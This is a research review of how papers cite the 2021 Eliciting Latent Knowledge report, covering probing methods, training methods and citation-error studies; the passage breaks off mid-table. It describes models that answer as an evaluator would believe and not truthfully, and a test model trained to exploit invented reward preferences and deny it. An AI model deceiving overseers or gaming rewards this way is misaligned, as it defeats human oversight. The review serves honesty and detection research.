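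- *Truthful AI* is a proposal for norms against AI systems that deliberately misrepresent reality. The human simulator shows how hard such norms might be to satisfy.
- *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. If a single neuron stood for the diamond's presence, people could read the answer off it. When the concept is a complicated function of thousands of neurons, an interpreter may invent a structure that isn't there.

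The report, including its appendices and 114 footnotes, doesn't mention factual probing, prompt search, expert systems or student modeling. It also doesn't name Petroni, Jiang, Shin or their test sets. It uses language models as examples of systems whose internal workings are hard to understand. Christiano and colleagues wrote that as these models improve, it may become unclear whether their words express their own beliefs or predict what a human would say.

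The closest thing in the report to a factual probe is an example in an appendix, where Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". The example concerns why Bob gave this correct answer, and in particular whether he remembered it from school or a tiny machine in his head worked it out and made him say it. LAMA would mark the answer correct in either case.

Papers on fine-tuning have a better reason to cite the report. Christiano and colleagues describe their baseline strategy, training the reporter on easy questions, as fine-tuning a model to answer questions about its "latent knowledge". A footnote extends the problem to any system that learns by gradient descent and has picked up knowledge that helps reduce its loss, which includes language models. A paper that fine-tunes on easy questions and tests on hard ones could fairly cite the report for the proposal or for the risk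 that it fails. Citing it as evidence that fine-tuning brings out latent knowledge would misstate its conclusion, because Christiano and colleagues rejected the baseline as insufficient.

The report also leaves room for confusion by treating "knowledge" loosely. It gives no formal definition, only a list of signs that together would be strong evidence that a model knows something. One sign is that something in the model's computation tracks a fact and helps reduce the model's loss because it tracks that fact. BERT's representation of Dante's birthplace could easily meet this criterion. The report's idea of *knowing* is therefore broad enough to include stored facts, even though the problem it poses concerns answers that people can't check.

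### A formal version of the problem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, replaced the informal account with definitions and theorems. They used causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. The arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides.

In the report's main example, an AI answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed that its developers can also see. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI can make an informed guess about it. But the developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't reward the AI based on whether its guess was right.

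A variable is *observable* to an agent if it feeds directly into the agent's decision, and *latent* otherwise, so "latent" is relative to an observer. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle found it through a telescope in 1846. In the ELK problem, Friedl and colleagues take the word to mean latent for whoever is asking the questions. They point out that the 2021 report never specified this. The AI may be able to observe the variable, or may have to infer it from data that the people also have but can't interpret, such as raw laser readings from a drone.

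They then define ELK as the problem of finding a training strategy that produces an agent with three properties:

- It can answer questions about the value of any variable in the environment.
- It is *robustly capable*, meaning that it acts optimally for its training objective even when the environment changes. If the wind gauge jams at zero and the AI learns of this, for example, it stops relying on the gauge.
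- It is *honest*.

The developers can choose the training data, the objective and the algorithm, but the objective can depend only on variables they can observe. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *z*,

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = z | what the agent observes)

where P is the agent's own probability. In other words, an honest agent gives its best guess. An answer is truthful if *Y* really is *y*. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful.

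Friedl and colleagues first proved that, in suitable environments, a capable enough agent's best guess is always correct if its observations determine the answer. Honesty and truthfulness then coincide, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. But to give that reward, developers need to know which answers are true.

Their next theorem is that if the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* in training, meaning mistakes that the agent can predict from what it observes, every robustly capable agent will copy them. The 100 mislabeled cases in the invented example would have this effect if the human simulator could tell when people would be fooled. Making the agent more capable doesn't help, because it will then be better at predicting the mistakes. Random mistakes do less harm because the agent can't predict them.

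The impossibility theorem allows for a perfect evaluator. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in a training set but miss the subtle bugs in harder programs. The proof has three steps:

1. In training, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will think is true" reward exactly the same behavior.
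2. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training.
3. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, that agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess.

So if a training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, it may produce the dishonest one. Friedl and colleagues call the dishonest agent an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator doesn't have to be a person.

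The title is stronger than the result. The theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible but gives no probability for it. The result also follows largely from the assumption of indifference, since a strategy that might produce any capable agent might produce a bad one. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what the developers know, so the theorem wouldn't apply if gradient descent strongly favored direct translators and the developers had good reason to believe this. It also doesn't apply to a penalty that successfully favors the honest reporter, which is what Christiano and colleagues were looking for. Using interpretability to give feedback is another open possibility, which Friedl and colleagues list as future work.

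Some of their other assumptions simplify the problem. Questions can ask only for a variable's value, which excludes "What would have happened if the guard had stayed?" The theorems on truthfulness and learnable mistakes cover almost all environments of a certain kind, in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its reward. The agent and the developers also share the same variables, so the mismatch between concepts that took up most of the 2021 report cannot arise. This last assumption arguably makes the impossibility result more worrying, because the tie remains even when both sides have the same idea of a diamond.

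### The older meanings under this definition

If developers could observe every variable, they could reward true answers directly, and the theorem would not apply because it assumes a mistaken evaluator. The same is true of factual probing, because the tester has an answer key. Factual probing also measures only what a model has stored, while the definition requires a way to train an honest model.

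Prompt search usually does not change the model's parameters, whereas a training strategy, as Friedl and colleagues use the term, produces a retrained agent. Soft prompts are an intermediate case because gradient descent adjusts them. But Qin and Eisner used known answers both to train their prompts and to grade them, so they could always tell which prompts worked.

Capability elicitation meets only part of the definition. An evaluator who gets a locked model to write a working program has shown that the model is capable, whether or not it believes the program works. Honesty matters once the evaluator can't test the program and has to ask the model whether the program is safe to run.

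Friedl and colleagues also distinguish ELK from the older practice of eliciting probabilities from experts. Statisticians have designed scoring rules under which forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe. These rules require the actual outcome, which the developers don't have when the variable is latent. Economists have similar methods for eliciting private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner receives the object. An AI system in everyday use may get no reward for a particular honest answer, so its training has to make it honest without one.

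## What papers cite the 2021 report for

To tell whether a paper cites the 2021 report for fill-in-the-blank tests, prompt search or ordinary fine-tuning, one has to read the sentence or two that refer to the report and see what the citation supports. The paper's title and reference list aren't enough, because the same few words appear in all of these literatures.

### Where the papers came from

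The papers below came from a short list of likely cases and from ten topic searches of a large online archive of preprints. A passage in one of them may do any of the following:

- describe the ELK problem accurately
- cite the report for the right subject, but apply it to something narrower or looser
- cite the report for factual recall, prompting or fine-tuning in general, which would be a misattribution
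- use words such as "latent knowledge" or "elicit" with another source, or with none

This sample can't show how common each use is. It includes only six passages that cite the report, and none came from a citation index, a database that lists the papers citing a given work. Searching for "latent knowledge" also favors papers that take the idea seriously. A careless citation could easily appear in the introduction of a paper on legal or medical software that never uses the phrase again.

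Six passages would be too few to tell whether papers misuse the report, even if they were chosen at random. If 5 percent of citing papers misused it, the chance of seeing no misuse among six would be 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. A reader would need 59 randomly chosen papers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that misused it. The sorting applies to passages rather than whole papers, because a paper that credits someone else in one passage may also cite the report in another.

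### Finding answers without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to identify what a model represents as true without relying on its output or on any correct answers. Several of the later papers discussed here cite this work, sometimes where one would expect them to cite the 2021 report.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe on the model's activations:

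1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". For "Are cats mammals?", the first is true and the second is false.
2. Run the model on both statements and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". This makes it harder for the probe to succeed by detecting the word "Yes".
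4. Train the probe to convert the activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true.

With no labels to learn from, the probe has to rely on the logic of true and false statements. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training therefore minimizes

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

averaged over all the questions. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the second term, the probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything, but with it that strategy costs 0.25 per question.

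Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten collections of questions, on subjects ranging from film reviews to common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of the collections. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias toward one option, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with correct labels was right 83.7 percent of the time.

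A four-point improvement is modest, but it's surprising that a method with no labels could even match the model's own answers. CCS splits the statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way to make this choice, in principle, without labels.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions, in case a model would imitate the mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's output fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. UnifiedQA seems to have contained information about the correct answers that its output did not reflect. However, they found that starting the prompt with correctly answered questions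 had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

CCS's loss can't solve the ELK problem by itself, because it can't separate a direct translator from a human simulator. A person who has watched a doctored video also says confidently either that the diamond is there or that it isn't, so a probe that tracked what that person would say could get a loss as low as one that tracked the truth. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model besides truth would meet their conditions, and they acknowledged that they hadn't tested a model that was actively lying. The failures that Canavan and colleagues found in unsupervised methods suggest that other features can be a serious problem.

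When citing the 2021 report, Burns and colleagues wrote that ELK, like their own problem, concerns getting knowledge from models when people can't evaluate that knowledge. They added that the report treats this as a "worst-case theoretical problem", whereas they thought experiments with existing models could make progress on it. Both statements are accurate. The only error is in the reference entry, which dates the report to 2022.

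The same part of the paper also discusses "eliciting what models know" by prompting, citing work on prompting. Burns and colleagues used "elicit" for two different things within a page and cited separate sources for each.

Friedl and colleagues are similarly precise, and they credit Christiano and colleagues with introducing the problem and discussing many of its difficulties informally.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

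In 2023 Collin Burns and a different group of colleagues published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities with Weak Supervision*. They fine-tuned a stronger model on labels from a weak model, some of which were wrong. The weak model stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are.

A strong model could learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes. According to the summary in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, it avoided some of them but not all. It also did better when the researchers first trained it, without labels, on material related to the task. One explanation is that the strong model already has a good idea of the task, so it learns the intended rule more easily than the teacher's exact pattern of errors.

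This work is hard to assign to one meaning of "elicit". Its subtitle refers to capabilities, and researchers can score the strong model's answers. But Mallen and colleagues describe it as a test of whether fine-tuning on flawed data can reliably elicit a capable model's latent knowledge. Their description seems fair, because the experiment simulates a situation in which the only available teacher makes mistakes that nobody can correct.

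An imperfect teacher is also a central difficulty in the 2021 report, because training on people's mistaken labels favors the human simulator. A strong model that avoids some of its teacher's mistakes is encouraging evidence about ordinary training, but Christiano and colleagues would not have accepted it as a solution, because they wanted a method that works even when the mistakes are easy to learn.

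### From a problem to a search through activations

To test their probes, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each model answered correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and made a particular kind of mistake if it mentioned "Bob". In the addition set, the mistake was to accept as true a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 34 = 56.

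They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. On hard questions, probes trained on Bob's answers averaged 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. Their best method, which used correct labels for Alice's easy questions, covered 75 percent of the distance from 0.53 to 0.87.

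CCS covered 54 percent of the distance when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. The second result counts against CCS because the method was intended for people without labels, who may not know which of a model's answers to trust.

Another of their methods learns what the activations usually look like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual, without trying to find the right answer. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. A SmartVault owner with such an alarm would know to distrust the video, but not what had happened to the diamond.

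Mallen and colleagues credit the 2021 report with introducing ELK, which they call an "approach for scalable oversight", meaning the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They say ELK aims to find "patterns in an AI's activations that robustly point to the truth". They also summarize the original problem well when they say the main difficulty is finding patterns that still work on questions whose answers people can't verify.

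The rest of the description is narrower than the report. Christiano and colleagues posed a problem and left open how to solve it. Their reporter reads the predictor's internal state, so a probe is a natural approach, but they also considered better-informed labelers and penalties on the reporter's size or computation time. A reader of only the later description might think ELK is a probing method.

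Mallen and colleagues also set a lower standard of success than the 2021 report, which demands a strategy that survives every plausible counterexample. They say that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources of information, as long as it makes different mistakes. This is sensible if one is combining several sources.

Their experiment does contain an ambiguity like the one between the two reporters. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn to track either the correct answer or what the model is about to output, because the two are the same in those prompts. They differ in Bob's prompts. In the ELK problem, a reporter could learn to track either the truth or what a person would believe, but no available set of prompts reliably separates the two.

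*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes ELK in nearly the same sentences as the previous paper and also credits the 2021 report. It repeats the quirky-model experiment on recurrent neural networks, a different design from the one behind most language models. Because the two papers share wording, they aren't independent readings of the report, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

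*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a study of how a video-recognition model works internally, describes "the field of Eliciting Latent Knowledge" as looking for patterns in activations that track the truth when a model's output can't be trusted. It cites Burns and colleagues, who did look for such patterns, so the citation supports most of the sentence. Burns and colleagues took the name ELK from the 2021 report and credited it, but this passage does not credit the report.

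### Two training methods that cite the report

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* accurately summarizes the problem described in the 2021 report and cites the report with the correct authors, title and year. It then uses the idea to justify a method that doesn't involve the model reporting on anything.

The method attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example. When people use the finished model, they attach a description of a better evaluator than any described in training. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on slanted political writing labeled by slant, such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative", and then tested it with the label "unbiased".

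The trained model gave even-handed answers 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained on the same writing without labels. Shuffling the labels gave 49.4 percent, so the extra text alone didn't help. Before any of this training, the model was even-handed 82.0 percent of the time but refused to answer more often. The researchers wanted to test whether the method could undo damage from slanted training data, and it undid part of that damage.

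In the other experiment, a model had to classify a user's answer to a simple addition problem as correct or incorrect, and training rewarded it for agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. Labels indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. With the label set to 0 percent, the model marked wrong answers as correct 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without labels. The 21.6 percent figure is an average over nine training runs, six of which worked well and three of which didn't.

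*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites the 2021 report accurately but for a looser purpose. It treats latent knowledge as the model's idea of what an ideal evaluator would want, whereas the report means what the model has inferred about the diamond. These are different because a model may know exactly what an unbiased judge would be like and still describe the vault as an ordinary person would see it. The paper raises a related objection to its own method, that the model may treat the label as a clue to which real evaluator is behind it and ignore an ideal that has never existed.

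Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) cite the report more briefly in *Split Personality Training*. They write that earlier work (citing Burns and colleagues) established that models represent the truth internally even when their output is unreliable, and that this motivated methods to elicit latent knowledge (citing the 2021 report). But the report came out a year before the experiments that supposedly motivated it. The report is about eliciting latent knowledge, but it is an odd citation for "methods" because Christiano and colleagues found a possible failure in every method they proposed.

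The method is fairly close to the idea of a reporter. Dietz and colleagues fine-tune a small set of added parameters that stay off while the model answers a user, then switch them on and prompt the model to review its answer. A second model wrote the sample reviews for training, using the first model's answers to both a neutral prompt and a prompt encouraging bad behavior.

Dietz and colleagues tested this on a copy of a model that Anthropic had designed as a challenge for auditors. Its developers had trained it to exploit invented preferences in a reward system, such as one for country populations in parentheses, and to deny doing so. When they asked it to review its own answers, it never admitted to exploiting them. With the added parameters, it flagged 96.6 percent of the answers that exploited an invented preference and passed 95.3 percent of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model reading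 the same answers flagged only 46.1 percent.

The ordinary model was given everything an outside reader would see, so the difference suggests that the reviews drew on something the trained model had learned. Some reviews even named the invented preference. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four prompts, so the exact figures may make the results look slightly better than they are. They could calculate the figures because they knew which answers were tainted, and the sample reviews came from a judge with more information than an ordinary observer. The 2021 report also considered better-informed judges, but objected that a reporter might learn to imitate the judge.

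Cywiński and colleagues also list the report among their references, but an entry in a reference list doesn't show what claim the citation supports.

### A paper that credits the wrong people

*MechELK* contains the clearest misattribution among these papers. It is about ELK but doesn't cite the 2021 report. Instead, it says Mallen and colleagues (2023) "formally introduced" the problem and proposed CCS.

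Christiano and colleagues introduced the problem, and Burns and colleagues invented CCS, so both claims are wrong. Mallen and colleagues credit ELK to the 2021 report in their introduction, and they credit CCS to Burns and colleagues where they describe it. *MechELK* lists neither the report nor the paper by Burns and colleagues in its references. It also gets the name of CCS slightly wrong, calling it "Contrastive Consistency Search".

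*MechELK* accurately cites Mallen and colleagues for showing that quirky models still represent the correct answers. A paper can misattribute one claim to a source and correctly attribute another to it a few paragraphs later, so citations have to be sorted passage by passage.

Other entries in the reference list have similar problems. *MechELK* cites "Zou et al., 2023" for representation engineering, which adjusts a model's activations to change its behavior, but the matching entry is a paper on adversarial attacks against chatbots. Its source for "activation steering" is a paper about whether models' written reasoning is faithful. For weak-to-strong generalization, it cites a 2025 paper that extends the idea to several abilities at once, and it leaves out the 2023 original. The mistake about ELK probably comes from general carelessness with references, so it is weak evidence of how people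 understand the 2021 report.

A more serious problem is that, as the paper describes the method, a tester can use it only on questions whose answers are already available. For each question, the method compares the model's activations when the prompt ends with the correct answer to those when it ends with wrong answers. It uses the differences to pick out features that make the correct answer more probable, then adds those features to the model's activations and reads the new output.

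The owner of the SmartVault doesn't have those answers. Even in factual probing, where the tester has them, a method can't show that the model knew the right answer if it uses that answer to push the model toward it. The headline accuracy of 84.7 percent in *MechELK* is therefore weak evidence of latent knowledge. *MechELK* also wrongly describes a fall in false positives from 28.4 to 12.7 percent as a reduction of 34 percent, when the reduction is about 55 percent.

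### Papers that use the words and credit someone else

In the passages that turned up, papers on prompting and fine-tuning that speak of drawing out what a model already knows cite either a source other than the 2021 report or nothing. One might expect some of them to cite the report by mistake, since they use such language constantly and "Eliciting latent knowledge" would look like a suitable source to someone who had seen only the title.

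*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) says that instruction tuning and training on human feedback have become a central topic because such training "elicits knowledge" from language models. It cites many papers on both kinds of training. These sources suit the claim, which is about what the training does, not whether the model is honest.

*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that the knowledge in a tuned model's answers comes from the untuned model. It cites two studies that tested this. One compared the words models choose before and after instruction tuning and found that most of the changes were stylistic, such as different linking words. The other altered what the training examples taught and concluded that tuning mostly matches instructions to knowledge the model already has. The 2021 report contains no experiments, so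 it would have been a much worse source for this claim.

"Latent" also appears in work on reasoning. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), fine-tuning on 1,000 worked examples brought a model to the level of an early OpenAI reasoning model. The paper takes this to mean that the pretrained model already had a latent ability to reason, and that the examples taught it to write its reasoning out. This is capability elicitation, and the paper compares it to a natural precedent, *LIMA* (2023), in which 1,000 examples turned a pretrained model into a usable assistant.

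Research on unlearning, which tries to remove information from a model, has a similar problem. If a different prompt can bring the information back, it was never really removed. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes eliciting supposedly "unlearned" knowledge in this way. It cites earlier unlearning papers for the finding that such knowledge often comes back. Those papers restored it by editing the model or training it further.

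The phrase sometimes appears without a citation. *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024), for example, says that well-made prompts can "tap into the model's latent knowledge" when there are few labeled examples. This use is about as close to the older language-model meaning as any of these passages comes, and either Jiang and colleagues or Shin and colleagues would have been a good source for it.

Donoway and colleagues likewise open by asking whether fine-tuning "elicits latent capabilities" or teaches new ones, and they cite no one for the phrase. They almost certainly knew the literature on supervising stronger models, since one of them, Jan Leike, also worked on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. But they were measuring how much a model learns from its training examples, and that measurement doesn't depend on the ELK problem.

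In their passage on chat training, Wu and colleagues use "latent knowledge" to mean facts stored in a model. They cite an earlier study there because it also found lower scores after chat training, not as the source of the phrase.

In 2020, before the ARC report, Shin and colleagues described two ways to "elicit" a pretrained model's knowledge: training probes on its internal representations and giving it prompts. They cited separate work for each. The idea of eliciting knowledge from activations, which some later papers treat as the definition of ELK, was therefore already familiar. A paper that needs a source only for probing can cite many older ones.

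### No clear case of the expected mistake

The passages sort as follows:

| What the passage does | Papers |
|---|---|
| Describes the ELK problem accurately | Burns and colleagues; Friedl and colleagues |
| Cites the report for the right subject, but narrows or loosens it | Mallen and colleagues; *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*; *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*; Dietz and colleagues |
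| Cites the report for recall, prompting or fine-tuning in general | None found |
| Uses the words with another source, or with none | *MechELK*; *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*; *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*; *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*; *Continually self-improving AI*; *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*; *Evaluation of OpenAI o1*; Donoway and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |

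An invented example of a clear misattribution is "Good prompts can elicit latent knowledge from language models (Christiano et al., 2021)". Nothing like it appeared in the passages. The loosest citation, by Dietz and colleagues, is still about a model that conceals something.

This is weak evidence against the premise that papers routinely cite the 2021 report for the older meanings, because the search was short and covered very few papers that apply language models in fields such as law, medicine and education. Researchers in those fields have less reason to know the history of the phrase, and they often need a quick citation for the claim that a model "already knows" their subject.

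The errors that did turn up were about ELK itself. *MechELK* credits Mallen and colleagues for the problem, and *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* cites Burns and colleagues for the field. In both cases, a later experimental paper received credit that belonged at least partly to the 2021 report.

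## What citation studies say about misattribution

Most citation studies cover physics and medicine, but authors in any field can copy a reference or misremember a source. The studies give a rough idea of how often this happens and what signs it leaves. They help in judging citations of the 2021 report, because six passages are too few to estimate a rate from.

### Do authors read what they cite?

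When many papers give the same wrong page number for a source, some of their authors probably copied it from one another. Simkin and Roychowdhury used such repeats in *Read before you cite!* (2002) to estimate how many authors had looked at the original. Among about 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper, they found 196 with misprints, but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times.

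So 151 of the misprints repeated an earlier one, which means that authors copied each of the 45 errors about 3.4 times on average. If authors copy correct references just as often, there are about 3.4 copies for every reference that came from the original:

share that came from the original = 1 / (1 + 151/45) = 45/196 ≈ 23 percent

After some corrections, Simkin and Roychowdhury settled on about 20 percent. In *Theory of citing* (2011), they applied the method to 12 highly cited papers, mostly in physics. Their estimates ranged from 11 to 58 percent, and they concluded that authors copy 70 to 90 percent of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

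Two people could make the same misprint by chance. The 2002 paper put the odds at 1 in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit. That figure can't be right, because there are only 36 ways to get one digit wrong. The 2011 version allowed for about 50 likely misprints per reference. Even with so few possibilities, chance would produce about 4 copies of a given misprint, far fewer than 78.

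Some authors repeated their own misprints, and allowing for this raised the estimate from 23 to 29 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury also checked 88 of the misprints against the articles themselves and found that 16 of the references were correct there, so those errors were in the citation database.

A more basic objection is that someone can read a paper carefully and still copy its details from another reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury thought this was rare, since copying a reference used to take as much effort as typing it from the original. But their "readers" also included anyone who had consulted a trusted source, such as a good database. Their 20 percent is therefore an estimate of where authors got the details of a reference, and is weaker evidence about reading than the title suggests.

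Their method needs many misprints, so it would be hard to use on the 2021 report, an online document with no volume or page numbers. The papers they studied had 8 to 11 digits of volume, page and year that citing authors could get wrong.

A smaller study they describe shows a better way to detect copying. Two sociologists, Cole and Cole, had quoted a passage from the philosopher Ortega with three distortions. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and six of them contained all three distortions. Three shared mistakes in the same quotation are almost certainly not a coincidence, though a single one may be.

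### How often does a source fail to support the claim?

Citing a source that doesn't support the claim is a more serious error than giving the wrong page number. Medical researchers have measured how often this happens by comparing the claims in citing papers with the sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies covering 32,074 citations. They estimated that 16.9 percent of citations were wrong in some way and that 8.0 percent contained a major error.

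In one major error, a paper stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact "immediate memory span", and cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9 percent also includes secondary citations, which cite a paper for a claim it took from another source. These made up 5.3 percent of citations in the studies that reported them, and many researchers count them as errors.

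The rate of quotation errors hasn't improved since the 1980s, but estimates of it depend heavily on how researchers count. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put it at 25.4 percent using 28 studies. Some of those studies gave only the number of sources checked, although authors often cite a source more than once. When Baethge and Jergas later adjusted for this, using about 1.56 citations per source, the estimate for the same studies fell to 17.0 percent.

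Results also varied widely between studies, and deciding what counts as an error takes judgment. In seven studies that measured agreement between checkers, it was good but not perfect. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of citations to a single paper, so their figure is an average over many sources and may not apply to a long theoretical report from another field.

Citing the 2021 report for prompt search would be a major error by these standards, since the report doesn't mention prompt search. If papers made major errors about the report at the medical rate of 8 percent, the chance of finding none in six randomly chosen citations would be 0.92⁶, or about 61 percent. Confusing the ELK problem with an older meaning is only one of many possible major errors, so its rate would probably be lower. So it isn't surprising that the search found no clear case.

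The medical studies would lead one to expect the looser citations. Dietz and colleagues cite the report for "methods", which would probably count as a minor error. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* cites Burns and colleagues for the field of ELK, which comes close to a secondary citation.

### How a claim gains authority

Citation errors can build on one another. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the belief that a protein called beta amyloid damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He mapped the citations among all English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the belief, a network of 242 papers and 675 citations.

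He described three ways the belief had gained more authority than the evidence justified. Authors tended not to cite papers that weakened it, many papers repeated it without adding data, and some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a publishing blog, four of the most authoritative papers came from the same laboratory, and two of those used the same data without citing each other.

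In the same article on inaccurate citations, the blogger also made the easy mistake of writing that the belief was about patients with Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg's abstract mentions Alzheimer's only because beta amyloid builds up in the brain in that disease.

Mapping the citations behind a single belief can't show why authors chose them or how common citation distortion is. Researchers may also look for distortion in a field they already distrust. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar analysis of 51 studies of a type of lung surgery. An article questioning the surgery had only two citations in the network, which suggests bias. But the analysts were hardly neutral, since the paper calls the surgery's supporters "believers".

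*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) uses a more precise test. It follows two well-known claims about irrigation, one about food and one about water, from paper to paper until there are no more citations to follow. The citation network for the water claim, the larger of the two, had 2,926 documents and 2,803 citations. For each claim, the study calculates the share of citation paths that ended in a document that either made the claim without a source or didn't make it at all.

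The 2021 report would be a dead end in a network of papers about prompting. An author could cite a second paper that cited a third that cited the report, and a reader who followed the citations back to the report would find nothing in it about prompts.

Three papers describe ELK as a search for patterns in activations, which may be a mild case of the repetition Greenberg described. If enough others do the same, readers may come to think the 2021 report proposed such a search, but three papers are too few to show that this is happening.

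### Every citation of one letter

The question about the 2021 report concerns all the uses of a single source. The closest model is a 2017 audit by Leung and colleagues of a five-sentence letter that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1980. As Becker explained in a *BMJ* editorial, the letter reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received narcotics.

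Leung and colleagues found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each paper described the letter. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72 percent of the citations used the letter as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81 percent didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. CBS News quoted one citing passage that described a group of pain patients as "literally at no risk for addiction".

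The letter did report a low rate of addiction, so citing it for that isn't wrong in itself. The error is applying the result to people who take opioids at home for months or years. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 491 papers had cited the letter inaccurately because they left out the hospital setting, but that omission can be harmless if the paper's claim is narrow enough. Leung and colleagues also chose a letter that had become notorious, so the percentages are weak evidence about citations in general.

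The audit does show that writers can misuse even a short, easily available source. Anyone could have read the letter in a minute. The 2021 report is very long, so busy authors have a better excuse for relying on its title or on someone else's summary.

Most authors who misused the letter exaggerated a finding it reported. The 2021 report does not cover factual probing, so citing it on that subject would be a different kind of error. It does discuss fine-tuning, and an author could more easily exaggerate that discussion into a claim that the method reliably works.

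### References to papers that don't exist

Language models have added a new source of error by inventing references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked for invented references in 17,842 papers from three major language-research conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. They proceeded as follows:

1. They extracted about 742,000 references and kept those that mentioned one of the field's conferences or a large preprint archive.
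2. They searched several databases for each title, and flagged a reference if no title in the databases was at least 90 percent similar.
3. They checked the 4,104 flagged references by hand, stopping at the first false one in each paper. They counted a reference as false if they could find no such paper, or if at least two important details, such as the title and authors, didn't match.

They found false references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28 percent) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 percent). The rate at the latest conference was 3.7 percent. Several of the research areas with higher rates were new that year, including the safety and alignment of language models, where papers are likely to cite the 2021 report often.

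*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a similar trend on a smaller scale in papers on computing education. It identified 30 false references in 14 papers, all of them recent. At one conference, the number of false references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One false reference combined the title of a real paper with the names of well-known researchers who hadn't written it.

Both studies probably undercount false references, because the researchers counted only those they could show to be false. Neither study directly observed anyone using a language model. The timing makes language models a likely cause of much of the increase, but Sakai and colleagues warn against assuming that one caused any particular error. They found that Google Scholar listed a paper that doesn't exist, and that other authors had cited the paper. They also found a real paper on safe exploration whose first author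 was missing from its entries in both Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. An author who copied the reference from either database would have reproduced the error without using a language model.

A language model asked for a source on "eliciting latent knowledge" through prompts could easily suggest the 2021 report, with the right authors, title and date. Neither study would count that reference as false, because the report exists, and this is a larger gap for the present question. A person would have to read the citing sentence to notice that the report is the wrong source.

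### Possible explanations and their traces

A paper on prompting could come to cite the 2021 report in at least five ways, each of which would tend to leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Trace it would leave | What the cases show |
|---|---|---|
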